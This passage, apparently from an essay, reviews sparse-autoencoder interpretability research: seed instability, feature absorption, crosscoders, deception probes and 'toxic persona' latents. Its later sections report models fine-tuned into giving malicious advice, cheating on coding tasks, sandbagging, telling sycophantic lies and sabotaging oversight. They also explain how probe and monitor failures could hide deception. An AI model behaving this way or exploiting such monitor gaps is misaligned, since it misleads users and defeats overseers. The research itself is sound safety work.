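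Templeton and colleagues recall a dispute that shows how the wrong concept can mislead. Li and colleagues studied a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and tried to find directions for whether each square held a black or a white piece. They failed, which seemed to be evidence against the idea that features are directions. Nanda and colleagues then found directions for whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is. A black piece is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next, so a weighted sum that identifies black pieces on Black's turn identifies white pieces on White's turn.

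An autoencoder has an advantage here because nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. But people still label the latents afterwards, and they may give a vague label, or none, to a latent that makes no sense to them. The same bias affects searches for particular concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest autoencoder. They expected to find more in larger autoencoders, since rarely mentioned things were less likely to have a latent. They estimated that capturing something mentioned once in a billion tokens would require an autoencoder with about a billion working latents.

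But the model may not have a separate feature for every borough. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together be enough to identify New York City. Failing to find a New York City latent would therefore not show that the model had no information about the city.

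## Whether repeated analyses of one model find the same features

The poor matches that Bricken and colleagues found between two versions of their language model could have come from the models or from the autoencoders. Researchers can test the autoencoders' effect alone by training several of them on the same model and changing only the seed, the number that sets each run's random starting point. If the model has one list of features and the method finds it, every run should produce the same latents.

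### Matching latents between runs

Latents have no natural order, so the 500th latent of one run has no particular relation to the 500th of another. Researchers instead pair latents from different runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared both the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and the decoder direction, which the latent adds to the rebuilt activations. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, separately for the encoders and the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

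A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, is not a very strict threshold, but matches by chance are very rare because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. The distribution of similarities also had two peaks, one high and one low, which gave the researchers some reason to put a cut-off between them.

On Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30 per cent of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each shared 42 per cent. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as more runs were added. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in an average run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

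Many of these orphans were hard to interpret, but some had labels that predicted their activity well. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the second autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder would not have found the country-name latent or known that it was missing.

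The disagreement also depended on the type of autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues had penalized activity, whereas the newer TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the most active latents for each input and set the rest to zero. On GPT-2, autoencoders with a penalty agreed more from run to run than TopK ones. Longer training raised the overlap. Adding latents lowered it, which counts against the hope that a large enough autoencoder will find the complete list.

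### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers call an autoencoder's set of latents its dictionary. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged theirs, a single base64 latent split into the three they described. This is called feature splitting, and it raises the question of which dictionary has the right units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether any dictionary size produces canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of parts that cannot be divided further.

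One study trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. When two autoencoders were the same size, 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart in the other. The test for a counterpart was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignored the encoders. The autoencoders were also trained with a sparsity penalty. Autoencoders of different sizes differed more.

Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they called stitching. If the rebuilt activations improve, the latent has added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If they get worse, the dictionary now represents the same thing twice, and the researchers have to remove the old latents that overlap with the new one. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing close to it. Adding all such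 new latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent, which shows that small dictionaries are incomplete.

Large dictionaries have the opposite fault, because they have room for more latents that represent combinations, such as the word "the" in physics text. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, and represent the blue square with a single latent.

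Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 latents. It rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the units' labels, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

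This shows that many latents can be divided into parts that make sense. It doesn't show that the parts are more fundamental, because the meta-autoencoder is also trained to favour short sums and could have produced combinations of its own. The meta-autoencoder also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something that its six parts leave out. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task. That is sensible, but it leaves researchers, like Ripley and Deniker before them, without a rule for when to stop dividing.

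### Labels from networks that have learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a convincing label is evidence that a latent is real, even if the latent appears in only one run. The test involved training autoencoders on language models with random weights. It compared trained Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with several randomized versions of each.

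For each autoencoder, the researchers had a language model write labels for 100 latents. The language model then used each label to judge whether words in a set of passages had been marked in the right places. In many settings the labels did about as well for random models as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, the researchers also fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word. The scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the test doesn't always give high scores.

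A random network probably passes because it still treats the same word in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can then find a latent for that word, and a label such as "the word 'firm'" is easy to write and check. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, but in random models the range stayed narrow.

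The experiment shows that a high average score for labels is not evidence that a network has learned the features they describe. Heap and colleagues explicitly say that it does not show the latents of trained models are artefacts. It also does not undermine experiments in which researchers remove a latent and the output changes as its label predicts, since those test what the trained network does.

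In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, every decoder direction had to stay fairly close to its random starting point. Autoencoders restricted in these ways scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked about as well for making targeted changes to the model's output. If latents can do this well while staying close to their starting points, it is not surprising that different seeds lead to different latents.

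Repeating an analysis can reveal differences between models that feature labels do not show. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained autoencoders from many seeds on a trained GPT-2 and on one with random weights. A large share of the trained model's latents recurred across seeds. Most of the random model's latents did not, though they could still get high scores for their labels.

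### Making the runs agree

Some researchers think better training can solve much of the problem. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M and got an average decoder similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. The average was 0.96 for the most frequently active group of latents and 0.51 for the rarest. Matched latents with more similar decoders also had more similar labels. When a language model compared the labels on a scale from 1 to 10, the pairs with the most similar decoders averaged 8.3 and those with the least similar averaged 1.7.

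Song and colleagues' result suggests more agreement than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two are not directly comparable. Song and colleagues used a smaller dictionary, left the encoders out of the comparison and reported an average instead of the share of features above a cut-off. They also chose the training settings that gave the most agreement.

They support their case with a theorem from the mathematics of sparse sums. Suppose every list of activations is exactly a sum of *k* directions from a dictionary of *d*, and no two different sums of that kind give the same result. Then a suitable set of examples determines the directions completely, apart from their order and scale. The version they cite uses this many examples:

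n = k × C(d, k)²

Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* directions from *d*. For the toy experiment, with 16 directions and 3 active at a time, the theorem requires 3 × 560², or 940,800, examples. The experiment recovered the directions almost perfectly with only 50,000, so fewer examples are needed in practice. But with 16,384 latents and 32 active, the theorem requires about 10²⁰⁰ examples, and real autoencoders never reconstruct the activations exactly. The theorem shows that agreement is possible in a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, but it does not guarantee agreement for a language model.

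Song and colleagues also ranked TopK above autoencoders with a penalty, the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose found. Part of the reason may be that their penalized autoencoders had more latents that were hardly ever active, which pulled down the average. Gerasimov and colleagues side with Paulo and Belrose. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95 per cent of other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5 per cent. On GPT-2, with 16,384 latents, they found:

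| Type of autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| A learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable type thus describes the activations least accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling latents from many runs, keeping those that recurred most often, and briefly training the result. This fix is practical, but it selects latents for recurring across runs, so their recurrence is no longer independent evidence that they are real.

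Another way to get more agreement is to penalize large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tested this on Pythia 70M, and the share of working latents common to three runs rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty disabled most of the latents, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384 in one case. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600, while 2 per cent of 16,384 is about 330, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have had much the same effect.

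Agreement between runs also means little if their setups were too similar. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, which had probably helped the matching. Most studies of seeds, including Gerasimov and colleagues', also train every run on the same text in the same order, so some of the stable latents might not survive a change of order.

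### Red, green and blue, or yellow, cyan and magenta

Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment used 96 TopK autoencoders. Setting stable latents to zero did far more damage to the rebuilt activations, and to GPT-2's predictions, than setting four times as many unstable ones to zero. Stable latents were active only about two and a half times as often, so frequency alone doesn't explain the difference. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of labels for unstable latents and 11 per cent of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. Autoencoders trained from different seeds therefore seem to differ mostly in how they represent fragments of words and other details that individually matter little.

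Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at about 8 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many of the remaining latents are different ways of describing the same part of the activations.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model represents hue as a position on a circle, with red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta 60 degrees apart. The circle lies in a plane. An autoencoder needs at least three latents to reach every point of a plane, because latents cannot be negative. One run ends up with latents for red, green and blue, and another with latents for yellow, cyan and magenta:

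| Hue in the text | Active latents in run 1 | Active latents in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | red 1 | yellow 1, magenta 1 |
| Yellow | red 1, green 1 | yellow 1 |
| Green | green 1 | yellow 1, cyan 1 |
| Cyan | green 1, blue 1 | cyan 1 |

Both runs rebuild every hue exactly. If all hues are equally common, both have the same average activity, so they score equally well in training. Yet the closest latents from the two runs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, and by the usual test the runs would have no features in common. Their latents span the same plane but lie along different axes in it. All six latents would get sensible labels, so reading the labels would not reveal the problem. If the text mentioned red, green and blue much more often than the hues in between, run 1 would need fewer active latents and would score better in training.

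Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

The evidence from GPT-2 itself is less clear. The unstable latents in one run occupied a subspace (a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions) that fitted unstable latents from other runs nearly as well as those from the same run. But this subspace had an effective size of about 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768, and even a random direction would have roughly 60 per cent of its squared length in a subspace that large. The result shows that unstable latents are not pure noise, but it doesn't identify any small plane like the one for hue. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

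*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that such shapes exist. The researchers found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges colours, temperatures and days of the week along curves and curved surfaces. When they moved the activations gradually from the typical position for Wednesday to that for Thursday, the model's output also changed smoothly. An autoencoder can cover such a surface with latents that each respond to one small patch, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that autoencoders trained from different seeds could divide the surface into different patches.

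Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) complicate this account in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that crowded latents, whose directions are close to those of their ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, tend to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to put each latent. If one picks a stable and an unstable latent at random from their Pythia 70M autoencoders, the stable one is more crowded about 82 per cent of the time. Combining crowding with five other measurements from the same run identifies the stable one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for frequency of activity alone.

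Crowded latents do seem to recur across runs, rather than only looking stable because some direction in another run is bound to be nearby. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when matched latents were active. The median correlation was 0.90, and it was highest in the most crowded regions, while the second-closest latent in the other run was hardly correlated. This doesn't refute Gerasimov and colleagues, whose claim about shared subspaces concerns the unstable latents, which the check left out. But patches on one curved surface should be crowded, so if seeds usually placed them differently, crowding should predict instability. Since crowded latents seem to recur instead, different placement of patches is probably not the main source of disagreement between seeds in Pythia 70M.

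### Three explanations and how to test them

At least three things could explain the disagreement between runs. The model may have no unique list of units, or it may have one that sparse autoencoders miss. The unit that recurs across runs may also be larger than a single latent, like the plane in the example of hue.

Korznikov and colleagues showed that autoencoders can miss features known to exist. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three types only 7 to 9 per cent. All four still explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so a researcher without the true list might have thought they worked fairly well. The autoencoders mostly found the common features, which fits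 Song and colleagues' finding that common latents agree best.

In that experiment the researchers had put the list there themselves. If a real model also has one, better methods should converge on it across different seeds, texts and rules for what counts as a good dictionary. They would have to do so without anyone selecting latents for agreement. The plateau at 8 per cent suggests that more training alone won't achieve this for TopK.

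If the real unit is a group of latents, the groups should have the same effect on the model's output in every run, even where single latents don't. Testing this requires changing the model's activations, because two latents can point in the same direction and still be active on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) did this with two vision models, removing a latent's contribution, separately removing that of its partner from another run, and comparing the effects on the output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect.

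Between 12 and 70 per cent of the pairs of latents passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or used an autoencoder with random directions, so the passes were not due to chance. Li could predict nearly all the results from the cosines alone, but only by requiring a decoder similarity of at least 0.96. The usual cut-off of 0.7 is probably too low to show that two latents have the same function.

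Li also built replacements for a latent out of several latents from the other run, which is the right kind of test for larger units. If removing the group reproduces an effect that removing the single partner does not, the second run had the same information but divided it differently. The groups must be small for the result to mean much, because a large enough group could imitate almost any latent.

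Showing that no unique list of features exists is hardest, because a failure to find one could always be the method's fault. The best evidence would be two quite different dictionaries that predict the effects of altering the activations equally well, and that stay different with more data, longer training and any reasonable grouping of features. Leask and colleagues took a step towards such evidence with their results on dictionaries of different sizes, but they say they don't know whether canonical units exist.

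More than one of these explanations could also apply to the same model. Half of GPT-2's latents recur in nearly every run, so only the rest need explaining. A latent for a rare surname might be missing from most runs because the text contained too few examples, while a latent for yellow might be missing because latents for red and green did just as well. More text should make the surname latent appear in more runs, but it wouldn't affect the yellow latent if all the hues were still equally common.

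## Whether a feature's label holds in new contexts and after further training

A latent can recur in every run and still have a misleading label. The label usually comes from the examples that activate the latent most strongly, and it may not fit other text. Researchers can test the label by looking at what else activates the latent, trying new kinds of text, and examining the model again after further training.

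### Strong and weak activity

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe a latent in Google's chat model Gemma 2 2B that is active on questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences. Its activation reaches 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" The label "questions about emotions" fits both questions but doesn't show that the first is about the model itself, while "questions about the model's own feelings" fits only the first.

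The low value has the same possible explanations as the Golden Gate Bridge latent's weak activity on other bridges, and two questions are too few to choose between them. Choosing would require a larger set that varies whether a question is about feelings separately from whether it is addressed to the model. For example, "When were you built?" is addressed to the model but isn't about feelings.

Another of their latents, one of several related to refusals, had an activation of 47.9 on a remark about disliking French people and zero on a question about how to build a bomb. Anyone who labelled it "refusal" after reading a few examples would expect it to be active on both. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed weak activations that make no apparent sense among the main faults of autoencoders.

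### Feature absorption

A latent can also be inactive on obvious examples of its label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word, because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. One latent in Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words starting with S. It scored 0.81 on a measure that is 1 only if a detector finds every such word and nothing else. Yet it was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to "short" was active instead.

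The specific latent had taken over the general one's function. Removing its contribution reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent's. When the researchers then removed only the part of its direction that a simple probe uses to recognize S-words, what remained no longer had much effect on the answer. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

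It happens because combining two properties in one latent lowers the total activity, which is also why an autoencoder may have a single latent for "the" in physics text. If "starts with S" and "short" correspond to two directions at right angles, and the word "short" contributes 1 along each, two separate latents need a total activity of 2, while one latent pointing halfway between the two directions needs only √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore does better if the general latent is inactive on "short". The same reduction is possible whenever a specific property always comes with a more general one, as being a pig comes with being a mammal.

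Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four invented features. An autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the more specific feature was present. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, gives the example of a latent that might be active on 95 per cent of words beginning with S but miss an arbitrary 5 per cent.

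Researchers cannot detect absorption from a latent's strongest examples, because these leave out the cases where the latent fails to activate. For first letters, they can check for these failures with a word list, but nobody has a list of all the forms of deception. If a latent for false financial reports had absorbed part of a general "deception" latent, the general one would be inactive on those reports, and someone using it as a monitor would get no warning.

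Absorption is a fault of the autoencoder, not the model. The simple probe still classified "short" as an S-word, so the information was in the activations. The fault may be at least partly fixable, since Smith and colleagues mention that a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, seems to have reduced it substantially.

### "Living room" in French

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of them should work well on unfamiliar text, because it is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 sorting tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They compared probes using up to 128 latents with simpler methods, mainly an ordinary probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations.

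The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For each task, they picked the method that did best on practice examples and scored it on new ones. They picked an autoencoder probe for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes among the options slightly lowered the average score. The probes also did not help on average when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some examples were mislabeled.

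The researchers changed the test text for eight tasks, for example by translating it, and the autoencoder probe often did worse than the ordinary one on the changed text. One task was to recognize sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single latent, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one, so a better label would have been "the English words 'living room'". Similarly, the dividing line between Jewish and Sicilian children misplaced far more of those born in New York than of those born in Europe.

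Some latents with high scores also had wrong labels. One that picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The latent helped reveal this flaw, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary probe revealed it too.

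Smith and colleagues ran a similar comparison on one more practical task, detecting whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B was meant to do harm. They trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including harmless requests that sound dangerous. The ordinary probe scored a perfect 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new requests. Single latents did worse. Combinations of about 20 latents sorted the training requests almost perfectly but lost more accuracy on the new ones than the ordinary probe did.

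The autoencoder failed to capture some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar data and about 0.05 on new data. The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, though. The team had learned from a latent for question marks that only the harmless requests included questions, and they removed this and other giveaways before training any probe. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned to rely on question marks.

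Smith and colleagues were unsure how to explain the result. The autoencoder may have missed the model's concept of harmful intent, or the model may have no single concept of it, in which case the ordinary probe was combining many different clues. They also doubted that models contain a set of "true concepts" for autoencoders to find.

### Probes for truth and deception

The ordinary probe's near-perfect score shows that a probe can stay accurate on new data. Probes for truth and deception have a more mixed record. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate truthfulness probe for each of several tasks and tested each probe on the other tasks. Most failed to transfer. Most pairs of probes had directions with a cosine below 0.5, and transfer succeeded only between probes with similar directions. The word "orthogonal" in the title is a little exaggerated,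 since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions would be much closer to a right angle, so some of these probes may have had something in common.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found more order in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes for five kinds of truth transferred well to one another. But they failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and on lies in settings that reverse the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so at least one direction separates true from false in every dataset, but training on only one kind doesn't find it.

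A probe can also transfer perfectly for the wrong reason. *Rift* (2026) collected honest and false answers from a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, about 12 facts in each of three subjects: geography, science and history. A probe trained on one subject had an AUC of up to 1.000 on the others. The lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so testing across subjects could not rule out that the probe had learned the template instead of anything specific to deception. The paper acknowledges this possibility.

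Suppose a dataset has 500 deceptive answers, all from a model instructed to lie, and 500 honest ones from a model instructed to be truthful. A probe that detects the instruction to lie will classify all 1,000 correctly. Then suppose that in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to lie, it gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are deceptive. The probe labels every answer honest, so it misses all 20 deceptive ones but is still 98 per cent accurate.

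Calling this probe's direction a "deception feature" would repeat the skull typologists' mistake of inferring a kind from a form. The perfect score is evidence that the activations differ between the two sets of answers, but the sets differ in many ways besides honesty. Testing the probe on lies that share as little as possible with the training examples in subject, wording and motive would give better evidence. Even then, researchers would need to change the activations to find out whether the model uses the direction when it deceives.

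A 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, described in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), tested a harder kind of transfer. The researchers trained probes on instructed honesty and dishonesty and on role-play, then tested them on a model hiding insider trading and on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly at a task. The probes did well in several of these settings, but the researchers warned that the probes were not yet robust.

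Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined why such probes fail. They broke the training activations of Llama 3.1 8B into the directions along which the activations varied most. The directions that an ordinary probe weighted heavily seemed to reflect surface features of the training text, while others carried the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly. They had a language model read examples of each direction and pick the directions likely to apply elsewhere, then trained a new probe on only those. For reports about insider trading, the new probe closed 78 per cent of the gap between the ordinary probe and one trained on the test data itself, but for sandbagging it closed only 25 per cent. The model's activations evidently contain information that carries over from one kind of deception to another, though much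 less of it carries over to sandbagging.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Further training can change what a probe's direction detects. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods much better in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in the chat models made from them. Chat training had moved the direction for sycophantic lies away from the directions for other falsehoods.

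Researchers can look for such changes with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two versions of a model at once. Each latent has a single value for a given input but two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the chat model's. If training shrinks the base direction to zero, the latent seems to exist only in the chat model. The comparison uses the lengths of the two directions:

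Δ = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / longer of the two)

A latent with Δ near 1 counts as chat-only, one near 0.5 as shared and one near 0 as base-only. On Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found three well-separated peaks at these values, with 3,176 latents counted as chat-only. Sergi would have needed gaps like these between his ellipsoids and ovoids, but here the crosscoder's penalty on activity had produced the gaps.

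The first problem is a severe form of shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the latent's value is 1 whenever the concept is present. For a concept of strength *s* and a direction of length *d*, the loss is

(s − d)² + λd

which is smallest when *d* = *s* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 0.6, both directions lose 0.3 in length:

| Model | True strength | Length after training |
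|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1 | 0.7 |
| Base | 0.3 | 0 |

The true strengths give a Δ of 0.85, below the 0.9 cut-off for chat-only latents, but the trained crosscoder gives 1, so a concept that the base model represents weakly looks absent.

The second problem is that the penalty is the same whether the crosscoder represents a concept with one shared latent or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, so training does not favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

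To check the chat-only latents, the researchers calculated how much of each one's chat direction would best help to rebuild the base model's activations. For a truly new concept, the amount should be close to zero. Most of the 3,176 latents failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that had no penalty and instead kept only the most active latents in each batch of text. Most of its chat-only latents passed. They included latents for false statements by the user, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

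These latents also affected the output. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. At the start of an answer, the half ranked most specific to the chat model closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the old crosscoder, the same ranking did not separate the more important latents from the rest. The improved method still doesn't show whether chat training created a concept or only changed when an existing one becomes active.

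### Villains in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found some of the best evidence that a label can predict behaviour beyond the examples it came from, reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Betley and colleagues had already trained GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

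To find the cause, they used an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 latents whose activity increased most after the bad training, then added each one's direction to the original model's activations to see which caused misbehaviour. The latent most effective at causing it was usually active on speech by morally dubious characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" latent.

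Adding this direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The increase in the latent's activity also separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. The latent was already more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the usual test found no misaligned answers until the share was higher. The latent also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which passed the usual test but deceived more and sabotaged oversight. Skull typologists had no comparable record of predicting character from head form.

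The "toxic persona" label is still misleading if people take it to mean the only source of misalignment. Adding the toxic persona direction made the model suggest illegal actions more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas adding a latent for satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad data misbehaved in different ways, and none of their patterns matched the effect of any single latent.

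Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar latents in a study of four other models, whose weights are public, titled *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. By adding single directions, they made up to 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and they could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these latents, they found many stories about villains and domination.

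Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, start from the label instead of the latent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. From a description of a trait, researchers obtain one set of activations in which the model shows the trait and another in which it doesn't. They subtract the second average from the first:

v = average with the trait − average without it

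Researchers can add a multiple of a trait's vector v to a model's activations to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait. They can also use v to monitor the model and notice when training has changed its character.

The subtraction gives a direction for any description, even a muddled one, just as dividing the men of a town at their average height always gives a tall group and a short one. The evidence for a persona vector therefore has to come from what happens when researchers add or subtract it. Researchers later made ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions, and found that they could add these together to control several traits at once. This is useful, but it doesn't show that a model's behaviour naturally varies along the five dimensions psychologists use for people.

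### Trait or state

Neither kind of experiment shows that a model has a lasting character. A trait, unlike a state, would persist across situations and through ordinary further training. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Its misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent, which was a single ambiguous case. The same amount of training on correct but unrelated health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 per cent.

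This looks much more like a state than a trait, although the bad training left traces. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level even after longer retraining. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Context can change how active latents are, even without further training. In ordinary chat data, three latents for sarcasm were most active when a user had told the model to be a sarcastic assistant. High activation may therefore reflect the instructions in one conversation and be a poor predictor of how the model will behave in the next.

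The directions seem to last longer than the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder learned the toxic persona direction from general text, and the direction still worked after GPT-4o had become a chat assistant and after many kinds of fine-tuning. So it is reasonable to say that GPT-4o has a lasting ability to produce such a character. Calling a particular version toxic describes how active that ability currently is. But the fine-tuning in these experiments was brief, and Wang and colleagues warn that longer training might change a model's activations too much for the same autoencoder to stay useful.

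Showing that the toxic persona latent reflects a trait would require measuring many models repeatedly. If the latent were consistently more active in some models than in others across unrelated conversations, and the models kept roughly the same order after further training on harmless data, "persona" would be a good name for something lasting. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a few minutes of training on correct examples removed most of the difference.

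### Describing activations one at a time

Both industry teams that did much of this work have changed direction. Google DeepMind's team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority after its results on harmful intent. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to explain models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. That team now gives priority to work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This improvement makes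 the work more urgent, but it isn't evidence about whether features exist.

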